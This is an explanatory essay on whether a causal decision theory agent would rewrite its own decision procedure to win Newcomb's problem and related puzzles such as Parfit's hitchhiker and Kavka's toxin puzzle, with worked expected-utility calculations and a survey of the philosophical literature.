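# Would a causal decision theory agent rewrite itself to win Newcomb-like problems?

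## Newcomb's problem and what causal decision theory says about it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. According to causal decision theory (CDT), one of the two most prominent theories in the field, an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In everyday cases the rule is close to common sense. For example, a student deciding whether to revise for an exam should ask how much revising would raise the chance of passing, and whether that is worth the effort.

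Philosophers developed causal decision theory (CDT) in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. An agent who follows CDT in that puzzle usually ends up with the smaller of two sums of money.

### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, including that the predictor is very reliable.

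Write M for the million, K for the thousand and p for the predictor's accuracy. Nozick gave no figure for p. Take it to be 0.99, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, do. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Forecast was one box (opaque box full) | Forecast was both boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
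| Take both boxes | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) points out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original, unlike in some retellings, though the difference doesn't matter. In the restatement he wrote for Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick also closed the loophole of choosing at random by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty if it predicts that the agent will let a random event decide.

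People disagree about the answer, often with great confidence. Readers favoured taking one box in 89 of the first 148 letters they sent to Gardner about the puzzle, and taking both in 37. In most of the rest, they called the set-up impossible or contradictory, and in five they recommended some form of cheating. Philosophers still argue over whether two-boxing is rational, but CDT's recommendation is much less controversial.

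### Changing the act and nothing else

To apply CDT, the agent first lists the states of the world that matter and that its act cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem there are two: the opaque box is full, or it is empty. The expected utility of an act A is then

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A and S)

where the sum runs over the states S, P(S) is the agent's credence (its degree of belief) that S obtains, and u(A and S) is the utility of doing A in that state. Gallow, in his review *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, states the rule in this simple form. The important part of the formula is P(S), which does not mention A. The agent uses the same probabilities for every act it considers.

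The idea goes back to a letter that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in May 1972, published in 1980 as *Letter to David Lewis*. Stalnaker proposed weighting each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would come about." Since the choice in Newcomb's problem does not cause the forecast, the probability that the box would be full is the same whether the agent took one box or both, and equals the probability that the box is full. Stalnaker granted that an act can be evidence for a welcome state without helping to produce it, but he wrote that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for the act. Later versions of CDT, including Lewis's own, drop the conditionals and build the causal facts into the description of the states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they give the same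 recommendation in Newcomb's problem.

The rule is easier to see in a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The agent's predisposition, some settled fact about how it makes choices, has one arrow to the act and another to the forecast, because the predictor bases the forecast on the predisposition. The forecast and the act each have an arrow to the payoff. Anyone who merely watches the agent take one box learns something about its predisposition, and so about the forecast and the money.

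CDT evaluates an act as if someone had set it from outside. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as an intervention, a term from the study of causal models. The intervention removes the arrow from the predisposition to the act and leaves every other arrow in place. The act then provides no evidence about the forecast, so CDT considers only what the act causes, which is whether the agent gets the extra thousand.

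The comparison that matters to a CDT agent can also be understood as an experiment in which many agents face the same boxes and each is randomly assigned to take one box or both, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. The opaque box will be full about equally often in the two groups, so the group assigned both boxes will come out ahead by about K per agent. Comparing people who freely take one box with people who freely take both gives a very different result, because those two groups had different predispositions when the predictor looked at them.

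### The calculation

Suppose the agent gives a credence of 1% to the opaque box being full, and let utility equal dollars.

- One box: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The 1% follows from what the agent knows about itself and the predictor. An agent that knows it follows CDT expects to take both boxes, and it knows that the predictor is right about such choices 99 times in 100. It should therefore be nearly sure that the box is empty.

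Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing however likely the agent thinks it is that the opaque box is full. Let q be the agent's credence that it is full, M the $1,000,000 it may contain, and K the $1,000 in the other box. One-boxing is worth qM. Two-boxing is worth q(M + K) + (1 − q)K = qM + K, which is K more for every value of q. An agent that was 99% sure of a full box would compare $990,000 with $991,000 and still take both. If q changes while the agent deliberates, both totals change by the same amount.

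The totals also do not include p. It can affect what q should be but not the ranking, even when the predictor is certain to be right. Some philosophers think that such certainty changes the problem, since the choice then seems to be between M and K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with the causal theorists, because an agent that takes one box and finds the million would still have done better by taking both.

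This is a dominance argument. One act dominates another if it does better in every state, and two-boxing does better by K whether the box is full or empty. Such arguments work only for states that the act cannot influence. Revising affects whether the student passes, so she can't conclude that she should not revise on the grounds that the effort is wasted whether she is going to pass or fail.

The same restriction means that a CDT agent cannot divide the possibilities in Newcomb's problem into "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", because once the opaque box has its contents, the agent's act influences whether the forecast is right. If the box is full, for instance, taking both boxes would make the forecast wrong. If the agent could use this division, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, neither act would dominate, and one-boxing would have an expected payoff of $990,000, compared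 with $11,000 for two-boxing.

Evidential decision theory, CDT's main rival, replaces P(S) in the formula with P(S | A), the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. It therefore values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. It favours one-boxing whenever p exceeds 0.5005, the threshold given in *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026). Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1988), objected that this amounts to "managing the news" about matters the agent does not control.

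### Why the correlation does not move a CDT agent

Nozick supported the causal side with a story. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died young of a painful inherited disease, and if S was the father, the man will die of it too. The gene for the disease also inclines people towards scholarly work. The man somewhat prefers an academic career to one in professional baseball. But becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father, so he picks baseball to make an early death less likely. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career has no effect on who his father was, even though it should change his estimate of who it was.

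Taking one box in order to have a full box looks like the same error to a CDT agent. The parallel is persuasive, but it isn't a proof. Nozick pointed out in Gardner's column that whatever makes one case easy and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who relies on the parallel still has to explain why so many people find the disease case obvious and the boxes difficult.

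The CDT agent takes both boxes and fully expects to find the opaque one empty. Many of the letter writers misread the dominance argument, thinking that the agent hopes to outwit the predictor. Stalnaker noted that someone who has just taken both boxes should be willing to bet on not getting the million, and that someone who has just taken one box should bet the other way. The agent uses the correlation between its choice and the prediction to form beliefs and place bets, and ignores it only when comparing its own present options.

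A Newcomb-like problem is any decision in which the agent's choice correlates with something that affects the outcome but that the choice does not cause, so it need not involve boxes or a predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two players who think alike and must each decide, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. One player's cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate but has no effect on whether they do, so CDT recommends refusing. Gallow mentions voting, where one person's going to the polls is evidence that like-minded people are going too, although a single vote almost never changes the result.

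### The order of events

Newcomb's problem has four steps in a fixed order. The predictor examines the agent, forecasts its choice, and then either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. Finally, the agent chooses.

The predictor has to learn about the agent, but most versions of the problem include little detail about how. In Gardner's column, the predictor could be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains before predicting what they will do. In Gallow's version, an evil genius scanned the agent's brain several years before the choice. The time of reading is the moment when the information leaves the agent, and it can come long before the forecast. A predictor might scan a brain on Monday, study the scan all week and fill the box on Friday.

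The discussion of CDT so far has concerned an agent standing in front of the boxes. Suppose instead that the predictor has read the agent but has not yet filled the box. The agent can no longer affect whether the million goes in, because theprediction will rest on information already taken from it. If the agent could sign an enforceable contract, out of the predictor's sight, to take only one box, signing would cost it K and gain it nothing, so a CDT agent would refuse.

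The act could instead come before the predictor examines the agent. The agent's predisposition at the time of the examination causes the forecast, and the forecast causes the box to be filled or left empty. An act that changed the predisposition would therefore have a causal effect on whether the box is full, and CDT counts that effect, which could be worth almost M. The formula is the same as before, but whether the box is full is no longer among the things the act cannot influence.

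Several of Gardner's correspondents saw that the timing of the forecast mattered. They said they would take both boxes if the predictor made its forecast before they had heard of the problem. If the forecast came after they had begun to think about it, they would try to settle on one box so that the predictor could detect this. Some hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both, but Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor.

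The earlier standpoint also differs from the later one in what the agent takes into account. A CDT agent ignores what its options reveal about the forecast when it is choosing, but, as Gallow observes, it considers such correlations when it looks ahead to a choice its future self will make. At the earlier point, it can therefore see that a future self who takes both boxes will very probably find one of them empty. It can also see that this future self, reasoning exactly as it does now, will take both anyway.

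## What rewriting is worth before the prediction

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Sunday that a predictor will scan its brain on Monday, fill the opaque box or leave it empty on Friday, and let the agent choose on Saturday. The agent cannot persuade its Saturday self not to take both boxes, but it may be able to change how that self makes choices.

Binding means fixing a later act in advance, so that the agent makes no further decision when the time comes. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, compares the later self of a bound agent to an automaton that carries out a plan. An agent rewrites itself when it binds itself by changing its decision procedure. CDT has no special rule for such acts. Rewriting happens at a particular time and has effects, so the agent can value it the way it would value buying insurance.

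### The two effects of becoming a one-boxer

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2010) describes how an irrevocable resolution to take one box would have two effects if the agent made it before the predictor's examination. On Monday, the scan would show a one-boxer, and the predictor would very probably fill the opaque box. On Saturday, the agent would leave the thousand behind.

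An agent that rewrites itself to take only the opaque box gives up K, or $1,000, whatever that box contains. By influencing the predictor, rewriting also raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, which is worth 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $980,000. The agent therefore gains $979,000 on average.

On Sunday, unlike when it faces the boxes, the agent can divide the possibilities into "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", because rewriting itself does not change the probability of either. The predictor has not yet examined the agent, and it will be wrong in one case out of 100 whichever kind of agent it finds.

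- Rewrite: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- No rewrite: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

A CDT agent would pay up to $979,000 for the rewrite. The two totals match those that evidential decision theory gives on Saturday for one-boxing and two-boxing. On Sunday the theories agree because being a one-boxer at the time of the scan is both a cause of a full box and evidence of one.

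Yudkowsky points out that the CDT agent's preferences do not change, unlike those of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to change what he wanted. On both Saturday and Sunday, the agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to nothing. It restricts its later self and gives up the extra $1,000 in order to influence the predictor.

Yudkowsky compares this to a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen. The first player plays safe because the second would exploit a generous move, and each ends up with 2. If the second player could bind itself not to exploit generosity, the first would move generously, and the second would get 3 while the first got 4. The binding is therefore worth up to 1 to the second player, but only if the first player knows about it. If the first player didn't know and played safe anyway, the bound second player would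 get only 1.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

Write c for the cost of rewriting. The rewritten agent can expect pM, and the unchanged agent can expect (1 − p)M + K. Rewriting is worthwhile when the difference exceeds the cost:

(2p − 1)M − K > c

The term 2p − 1 is the amount by which the rewrite raises the chance of a full box. It is zero for a predictor that does no better than a coin toss and 1 for a predictor that never errs. With the usual prizes and a free rewrite, the values are:

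| Accuracy p | Expected payoff with the rewrite | Expected payoff without it | Value of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 | $19,000 |
| 0.60 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
| 0.90 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |

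If rewriting is free, the agent breaks even when the predictor's accuracy is ½ + K/2M, or 0.5005. A cost raises this threshold, so if rewriting cost $100,000, the predictor would need to be right a little more than 55% of the time.

The same threshold applies when an evidential decision theory agent chooses between one box and two. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, called it "not a very high standard of reliability". Lewis also noted that the ratio of the thousand to the million may be somewhat higher in value than in dollars, since extra money tends to matter less to people who already have a lot. This would raise the threshold only slightly. If the million were worth only 100 times as much to the agent as the thousand, break-even accuracy would be 0.505.

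Lewis measures reliability by averaging the predictor's accuracy about two-boxers and its accuracy about one-boxers. The rewriting formula works with the same average. If a predictor is right about 99% of two-boxers but only 60% of one-boxers, rewriting raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 60% and is still worth $589,000.

The cost c need not be money. Yudkowsky imagines an agent so proud of its way of thinking that no bribe could persuade it to act as if its choice controlled the box. This agent would refuse the rewrite, and the refusal would be correct under CDT, because the agent values its way of thinking at more than $979,000. An agent that cared only about money would accept.

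### Before and after the predictor has its information

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, bases his solution on the difference between Sunday and Saturday. He divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has gained the information it will use. In the example, the first stage ends with the reading on Monday, four days before the predictor touches the box. During that stage the agent can influence whether the million goes in, and Burgess recommends that it commit itself to one-boxing. Once that stage is over, he thinks the evidence supports taking both boxes.

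According to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's paradox*, Burgess repeatedly denied that his recommendations amount to a plan to commit on Sunday and switch on Saturday. The agent should commit with no intention of wavering. Two-boxing is the best remaining option for someone who reaches the later stage without having committed, and that person has already lost the million by not preparing. The article adds that, on Burgess's view, we are all currently in the earlier stage.

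Burgess defends two-boxing, but people on other sides of the debate also accept the advice for the stage before the prediction. Schwarz doubts that anyone can rationally decide to take one box when the time comes, yet calls it "uncontroversial" that an agent who knows about the problem before the prediction should commit to one-boxing if it can. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), who propose a rival to CDT in *Functional Decision Theory*, also think a CDT agent would eagerly take the opportunity to commit.

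Yudkowsky (2010) compares two programs for an agent that can edit its own decision procedure: ordinary CDT, and a version with an exception for Newcomb's problem, where it takes only the opaque box. A CDT agent that expects to face the problem soon will calculate that keeping the old program leads to $1,000 and installing the new one leads to $1,000,000. The sums are round because the predictor in this version has made a thousand forecasts without error, which amounts to setting p at 1.

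Yudkowsky concludes only that leaving CDT unchanged is not the agent's best option. The agent prefers the amended program to its current one, but it might prefer some third program to both. The blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* says that an AI that two-boxes will modify itself to one-box if it considers in advance that it might face a Newcomb-like problem.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

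Nobody has met a predictor that is right 99 times in 100 about which boxes people will choose. In a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the predictor is an ordinary stranger.

A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once home, he would be worse off if he paid, so he knows he would break the promise. The driver can tell, so she leaves him in the desert for the night.

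Parfit gave no figures, so suppose the reward is $100, the trip costs the driver $20 in time and fuel, and getting home is worth $1,000 to the traveller. If the driver cares only about money, she should offer the ride when she thinks the chance of payment is above 20%. Suppose she starts out thinking payment is 50% likely, and her impressions of strangers are right 90% of the time. If the traveller strikes her as honest, she puts the chance of payment at 90% and expects $90 for a $20 trip. If he strikes her as dishonest, she expects $10 and drives on.

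Now suppose that the traveller can turn himself into someone who keeps such promises before he speaks to her.

- Rewrite: 0.9 × ($1,000 − $100) = $810
- No rewrite: 0.1 × $1,000 = $100

The rewrite is worth $710. The traveller pays the $100 only if he gets the ride, whereas in Newcomb's problem the rewritten agent gives up K even if the opaque box is empty.

The rewrite helps the traveller only if the driver reads people well enough for her impression of him to change her decision. If her impressions were right only 70% of the time, she would still give a dishonest-looking traveller a 30% chance of paying, and she would drive him home for an expected $30. She would then drive everyone, so the rewrite would cost the traveller $100 and gain him nothing. For these sums she needs to be right more than 80% of the time, which is demanding for a stranger at midnight but not superhuman.

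The more rescue is worth to the traveller, the less accurate the driver needs to be for becoming trustworthy to benefit him, provided she still acts on her impression. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, he is dying in the desert, rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him, and the fee is $1,000. Their driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, but *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an online article on the problem, says that a driver who is "fairly good at reading faces" could be enough. Even a small increase in the chance of survival can be worth more than the fee. If she were right 51% of the time, becoming trustworthy would be worth about $19,500 to him.

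Parfit's conclusion agrees with the calculation. He argues that, under a theory of pure self-interest, a person who would be better off with a different disposition has most reason to change it, as he would change his job or home. Under that theory, he says, it would be irrational not to.

When the traveller has to pay, he already knows that the driver helped him. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat the case as equivalent to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent can see the million before choosing. The predictor fills the large box if it predicts that the agent would leave the thousand on seeing the million. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that an agent bound to take only the large box when it is full can expect $990,010, compared with $11,000 for an unbound CDT agent. The last $10 of that $990,010 comes from the 1% of cases in which the large box is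 empty and the bound agent can take the thousand. An evidential agent would also want to be bound, because it too would take both boxes once it could see the million.

### What the calculation assumes

The figure of $979,000 depends on four assumptions.

1. The agent foresees the problem. If it first hears of the boxes on Saturday, CDT recommends taking both. If on Sunday it gives the problem only a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising, it should pay no more than $979 for the rewrite.
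2. The agent can rewrite itself, and the change still holds when it reaches the boxes.
3. It acts before the time of reading. A rewrite on Tuesday would cost K and leave the chance of a full box as it was.
4. The predictor reads the rewritten agent as accurately as it would have read the original.

Even a predictor with an excellent record may not meet the condition about reading the rewritten agent. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains why by modeling how a person's decision theory might affect the forecast. Suppose the predictor relies on age, sex and education, and does well because these influence which decision theory people follow. Changing someone's decision theory would not change any of the three, so the forecast would stay the same. A predictor that observes eye movements, body language or brain activity might detect the change, because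 a person's decision theory can affect those.

Sjölander considers a policy-maker who could choose a decision theory for a whole population, but the arithmetic is the same for one agent considering a rewrite. Let Δ be the amount by which switching from CDT to a one-boxing theory lowers the probability of a two-boxing forecast. Leaving aside any cost of switching, the switch raises expected winnings if Δ is greater than K/M, which is 0.001 for the usual prizes. If the predictor is as accurate after the switch as before, Δ equals 2p − 1 and the condition reduces to the earlier formula. If the predictor relies only on things the switch doesn't change, Δ is zero. For example, if such a predictor has forecast two-boxing from an agent's education, the agent will get nothing if it rewrites itself and takes one box.

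Yudkowsky and Soares describe a medical case in which Δ is zero for everyone. A lesion makes people love smoking and also tends to give them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm and gives pleasure worth $1,000. Smokers die of the cancer far more often than non-smokers. A CDT agent would still turn down an offer to bind itself not to smoke, even if the offer came before the cancer had spread, because it would lose the $1,000 of pleasure and the binding would not affect the lesion.

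## How rewriting differs from intending and resolving

If a CDT agent hears about the boxes on Sunday and understands its own reasoning, it can't simply plan to take one box instead of rewriting itself, because it can foresee that it will take both on Saturday. People, by contrast, carry out plans every day without changing how they make decisions.

### Binding and planning

Schwarz takes his notion of binding from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), which uses a puzzle to show why it matters that a bound agent cannot reconsider. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another, faster and faster, so that she has decided about all of them within an hour. She can stay in the Garden of Eden if she takes finitely many pieces, but must leave if she takes infinitely many. Above all she wants to stay,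 and after that she wants as much apple as possible.

Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. So if Eve is sure that her present choice doesn't influence her later ones, she does better to take each piece than to refuse it. Under CDT she should therefore take every piece, and she loses the garden as a result.

Eve could stay in Eden by binding herself to take the first million pieces and no others. Announcing the same plan would not help, because when the next piece arrived she would still do better by taking it. A CDT agent that has merely planned to take one box has the same problem. On Saturday it can still take the extra thousand, and its plan doesn't make doing so less attractive.

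Arntzenius and colleagues also mention that an agent might have the more modest ability to form an intention that makes a later act more likely without guaranteeing it. They think an agent with this ability should use it when doing so benefits it. The difficulty for a CDT agent is forming the intention at all.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a billionaire who offers someone a vial of toxin that causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, the person intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check for the intention. Once paid, the person may keep the money without drinking the toxin.

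Most people would accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the money will either be in the bank or not, and drinking will only make the person ill. Anyone who sees this in advance expects not to drink. Planning to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning does not help either, because people with that plan do not intend to drink and, as Kavka puts it, at most "intend to intend" to.

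Kavka explains the difficulty by treating intentions as dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act. The person has strong reason to form the intention but no reason to carry it out. He compares this to belief. People can't believe whatever they like because their evidence constrains them, and their reasons for acting similarly constrain what they can intend.

In this puzzle, the reading takes place at midnight. The CDT agent has much the same trouble with the boxes. On Sunday it is already sure that it will take both boxes on Saturday, so it cannot intend to take only one.

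An agent with less foresight, which never considered how the choice would look on Saturday, might sincerely intend to take one box. A predictor that looked only for present intentions would then fill the opaque box, and the agent would change its mind, take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. But if the predictor worked out how the agent would reason in front of the boxes, it would leave the opaque box empty.

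### Sticking to a plan without a device

Some philosophers think a rational agent could simply keep to its plan. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) contrasts three ways of making a series of choices. A myopic chooser adopts the plan it likes best without asking whether it will follow through. A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and considers only plans it will follow. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then makes its later choices fit the plan.

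A myopic Ulysses sails towards the Sirens expecting to keep going, but changes course when he hears their song. A sophisticated Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute Ulysses sails past untied. McClennen limits the comparison to cases in which the song changes what Ulysses prefers rather than simply overpowering him.

A CDT agent that foresees Saturday's choice is a sophisticated chooser, so it is willing to pay for a rewrite. McClennen objects that sophisticated choosers spend resources on commitment devices to get what resolute choosers get without them. These devices also restrict the choosers' freedom and can leave them helpless if things go wrong, as Ulysses would be if his crew mutinied while he was tied up. A resolute agent would decide on Sunday to take one box and do so on Saturday, without paying for a rewrite.

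A resolute agent in this sense keeps to its plan only if events turn out as it expected, and new information about the outcomes can release it from the plan. McClennen also grants that the case for resoluteness is weaker for agents who doubt their own ability to choose rationally.

A CDT agent cannot be resolute about the boxes because CDT satisfies a principle that McClennen calls separability. Separability requires an agent partway through a plan to choose as it would if it faced the remaining options with no earlier plan. So the plan a CDT agent made on Sunday gives it no reason to leave the thousand on Saturday, unless the agent values keeping to plans for its own sake.

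McClennen rejects separability on practical grounds. Sophisticated choosers end up with less by their own standards, and only their disposition to choose this way prevents them from doing better, so he concludes that they have a reason to change it. A CDT agent could accept this advice on Sunday if it had the means to act on it, but following it would amount to rewriting itself as a resolute chooser.

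### From a good disposition to a rational act

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, reaches a similar position from a story about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and the other's a week later. Both would do better by harvesting together, but the farmer who gets help first will then have nothing to gain by returning it, since he is about to sell up and retire to Florida and needn't worry about his reputation. His neighbour will help only if he sincerely assures her that he will help in return, and she is a good judge of sincerity.

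If the farmer judges each act by its effects from that moment on, he knows he won't return the help, so he can't sincerely assure his neighbor that he will, and he harvests alone. Gauthier thinks this farmer is wrong about his reasons and should compare whole courses of action. The most profitable course would be to give a sincere assurance and then break it, but he can't choose both together, because giving a sincere assurance includes intending to keep it. Giving the assurance and keeping it is the best course he can choose, and Gauthier holds that this gives him sufficient reason to help when the time comes.

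An objector might say that the reason is strong when the farmer gives the assurance and weaker once he has been helped. Gauthier replies that the farmer would foresee this change too, and so could not give the assurance sincerely.

Gauthier's earlier book, *Morals by Agreement*, applied the idea to dispositions. As MacIntosh summarises it in *Two Gauthiers?*, people should acquire a disposition to treat similarly disposed people morally, because having it benefits them most, and it is then rational to act on it. In the 1994 version, according to MacIntosh (2022), it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. This limit does not rule out drinking the toxin, because a day's illness with the million is better than good health without it.

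According to CDT, the disposition to take one box is worth having, but this does not make the act rational. Pruss (2010) shows how both claims can be true with the example of Tamara, who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. She would have received far more if she had been disposed to take one box, but slightly less if she had taken one box on this occasion, with the prediction already made.

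One reply to this distinction, in the online debate *desirable dispositions and rational actions*, is that acts only ever arise from dispositions. To take both boxes, a program would have to run an instruction that the predictor had already read. This is a good reason to doubt that any agent could reliably collect both prizes, but it does not settle whether leaving the thousand behind is the better act once the box's contents are fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), there is still no widespread agreement that drinking the toxin is rational.

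An agent that can rewrite itself does not need to settle this dispute. On Sunday it can still believe that taking one box on Saturday will be a mistake, and rewrite itself to make that mistake because doing so leaves it better off. Gauthier mentions this option when he says the farmer could give the assurance if he had some way of making himself irrational in just the right way.

### Spohn's early decision

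Spohn (2012), who had defended two-boxing since 1976, argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that CDT recommends one-boxing without any change to the agent. The usual causal diagrams include the agent's act but leave out the decision that produces it. Spohn adds the decision, by which he means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. He calls the enlarged model reflexive because it includes the agent's own decision.

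The argument then goes as follows.

1. The decision causes the act.
2. If the agent decides early enough, the decision also influences the forecast, because the predictor can detect what the agent has settled on.
3. CDT counts both effects, so it favours deciding on one box for the same reason that it favours an early rewrite.
4. A simpler model can leave the decision out again, but it still needs to represent the link between the act and the forecast. Spohn does this with an arrow from the act to the forecast. The arrow does not mean that the act changes the past. It records that the act and the forecast have a common cause, namely the decision.

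Spohn's answer to the smoking case depends on what the common cause is. In the familiar version, a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, and Spohn agrees with other causal theorists that someone with the desire should smoke. But suppose the desire itself caused cancer, other than through smoking. A rational person would then try not to have the desire, and so would not smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem is like this second version, with the decision in place of the desire.

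That comparison fits an agent that decides before the predictor reads it, but it fits less well when someone first hears of the boxes while standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that such a person may have been committed to one-boxing all along without having thought about it, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He concedes this may be the weak part of his account.

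The early decision also poses a problem. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, and even not thinking that one might. His model allows exactly one decision per act, and an agent that expects to decide again about the same act has not yet decided. But a CDT agent that foresees Saturday's calculation does expect to decide again. The model leaves out this later choice, which made it so hard to intend to drink the toxin, and an ordinary CDT agent would need some way to become the kind of agent the model describes. Schwarz reads Spohn as recommending that people bind themselves in advance.

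### What a rewrite has to do

Kavka's victim hears several suggestions for how he could form the intention. He could promise someone who would never release him from it, sign an agreement to give everything he owns to his least favourite political party if he doesn't drink the toxin, or hire a hitman to kill him if he doesn't. The contract forbids all such arrangements, along with hypnosis.

External devices like these do not change how the agent makes decisions. Suppose a CDT agent signs a contract on Sunday to forfeit $2,000 if it takes both boxes. On Saturday, two-boxing is worth $1,000 less to it than one-boxing, so it still applies CDT and takes one box. The penalty does not strictly bind the agent, because it still makes a decision. A lock on the transparent box would remove the option of taking both and leave nothing to decide. A rewrite changes how the agent chooses, while the boxes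 and payoffs stay the same.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of change with a story from Parfit. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family even if he obeys, so that nobody can describe the getaway car to the police. He takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and he staggers about, telling the robber to go ahead and kill the children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best move is to leave before the police arrive.

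A rewrite has to satisfy three conditions to do its work.

An agent that resolves to take one box has not rewritten itself if it still runs the old calculation on Saturday. A rewrite that might fail can still be worth attempting. If the attempt works nine times in ten, and the predictor reads whichever agent results, it is worth nine-tenths of $979,000, or $881,100. Eve needs something much more reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that if her binding had even a one-in-ten-million chance of failing at each piece, independently of the others, she would be certain to end up taking infinitely many.

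The later self must also be unable to undo the change if undoing it would be profitable. Suppose an agent installs a one-boxing routine but keeps a copy of the old one and leaves CDT in charge of which routines to run. On Saturday, restoring the old routine would be free and would gain the agent $1,000, so the agent would restore it. A good predictor would foresee this on Monday and leave the opaque box empty. The rewrite must therefore change the part of the agent that decides about rewrites, or make restoration expensive. If restoring the old routine cost $1,500, the agent would leave the new one in place, because it could gain only $1,000 by switching back.

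Finally, the predictor's method has to detect the change. The drug in Parfit's story works because the robber can see its effects. If it had left the man looking calm while destroying his judgement, the robber would have kept threatening the man's family.

### Executing a plan and deciding by a new rule

Schwarz argues that on Saturday a bound agent only carries out its plan, so it ends up with one box without deciding then to take it.

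This description suits a rewrite that installs a fixed act better than one that installs a new rule of deliberation. Suppose the agent's new program tells it to choose whichever act the most successful agents in its situation are disposed to choose. On Saturday it would consider both options, recognise that agents disposed to take one box usually leave with the million, and take one box for that reason. Schwarz himself notes that such an agent need not choose blindly, and he counts functional decision theory among the theories that result from generalising the idea of binding in this way.

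Such an agent does decide on Saturday, so its old self has bound it only in the looser sense that Sunday's choice of a rule settled what it would later decide. The old procedure plays no further part in the decision. Schwarz's claim survives only as a point about rationality. By CDT's standards, the new agent deliberates, reaches the wrong answer and gives up K, although its answer is right by the standards of its new rule.

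The two kinds of rewrite can also lead to different acts. If the predictor announced on Saturday that it had ignored its scan and tossed a coin to decide whether to fill the box, an agent rewritten to perform a fixed act would still take only the one box and leave the thousand. An agent rewritten to follow the new rule would see that being disposed to take one box no longer helped anyone, and would take both.

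### Rewriting as an action in a formal model

Computer scientists have modelled self-modification without discussing Newcomb's problem. In the model of Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the policy that will choose its next action. Keeping the current policy is one option among many. What they call a realistic agent values an action by

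Q(h, a, π′) = E[u(h, a, e) + γV(π′, h, a, e)]

where h is the history so far, a is the act in the world, π′ is the next policy and e is what the agent observes next. The function u is the agent's present utility function, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. V is the value of leaving all further choices to π′, again as measured by u.

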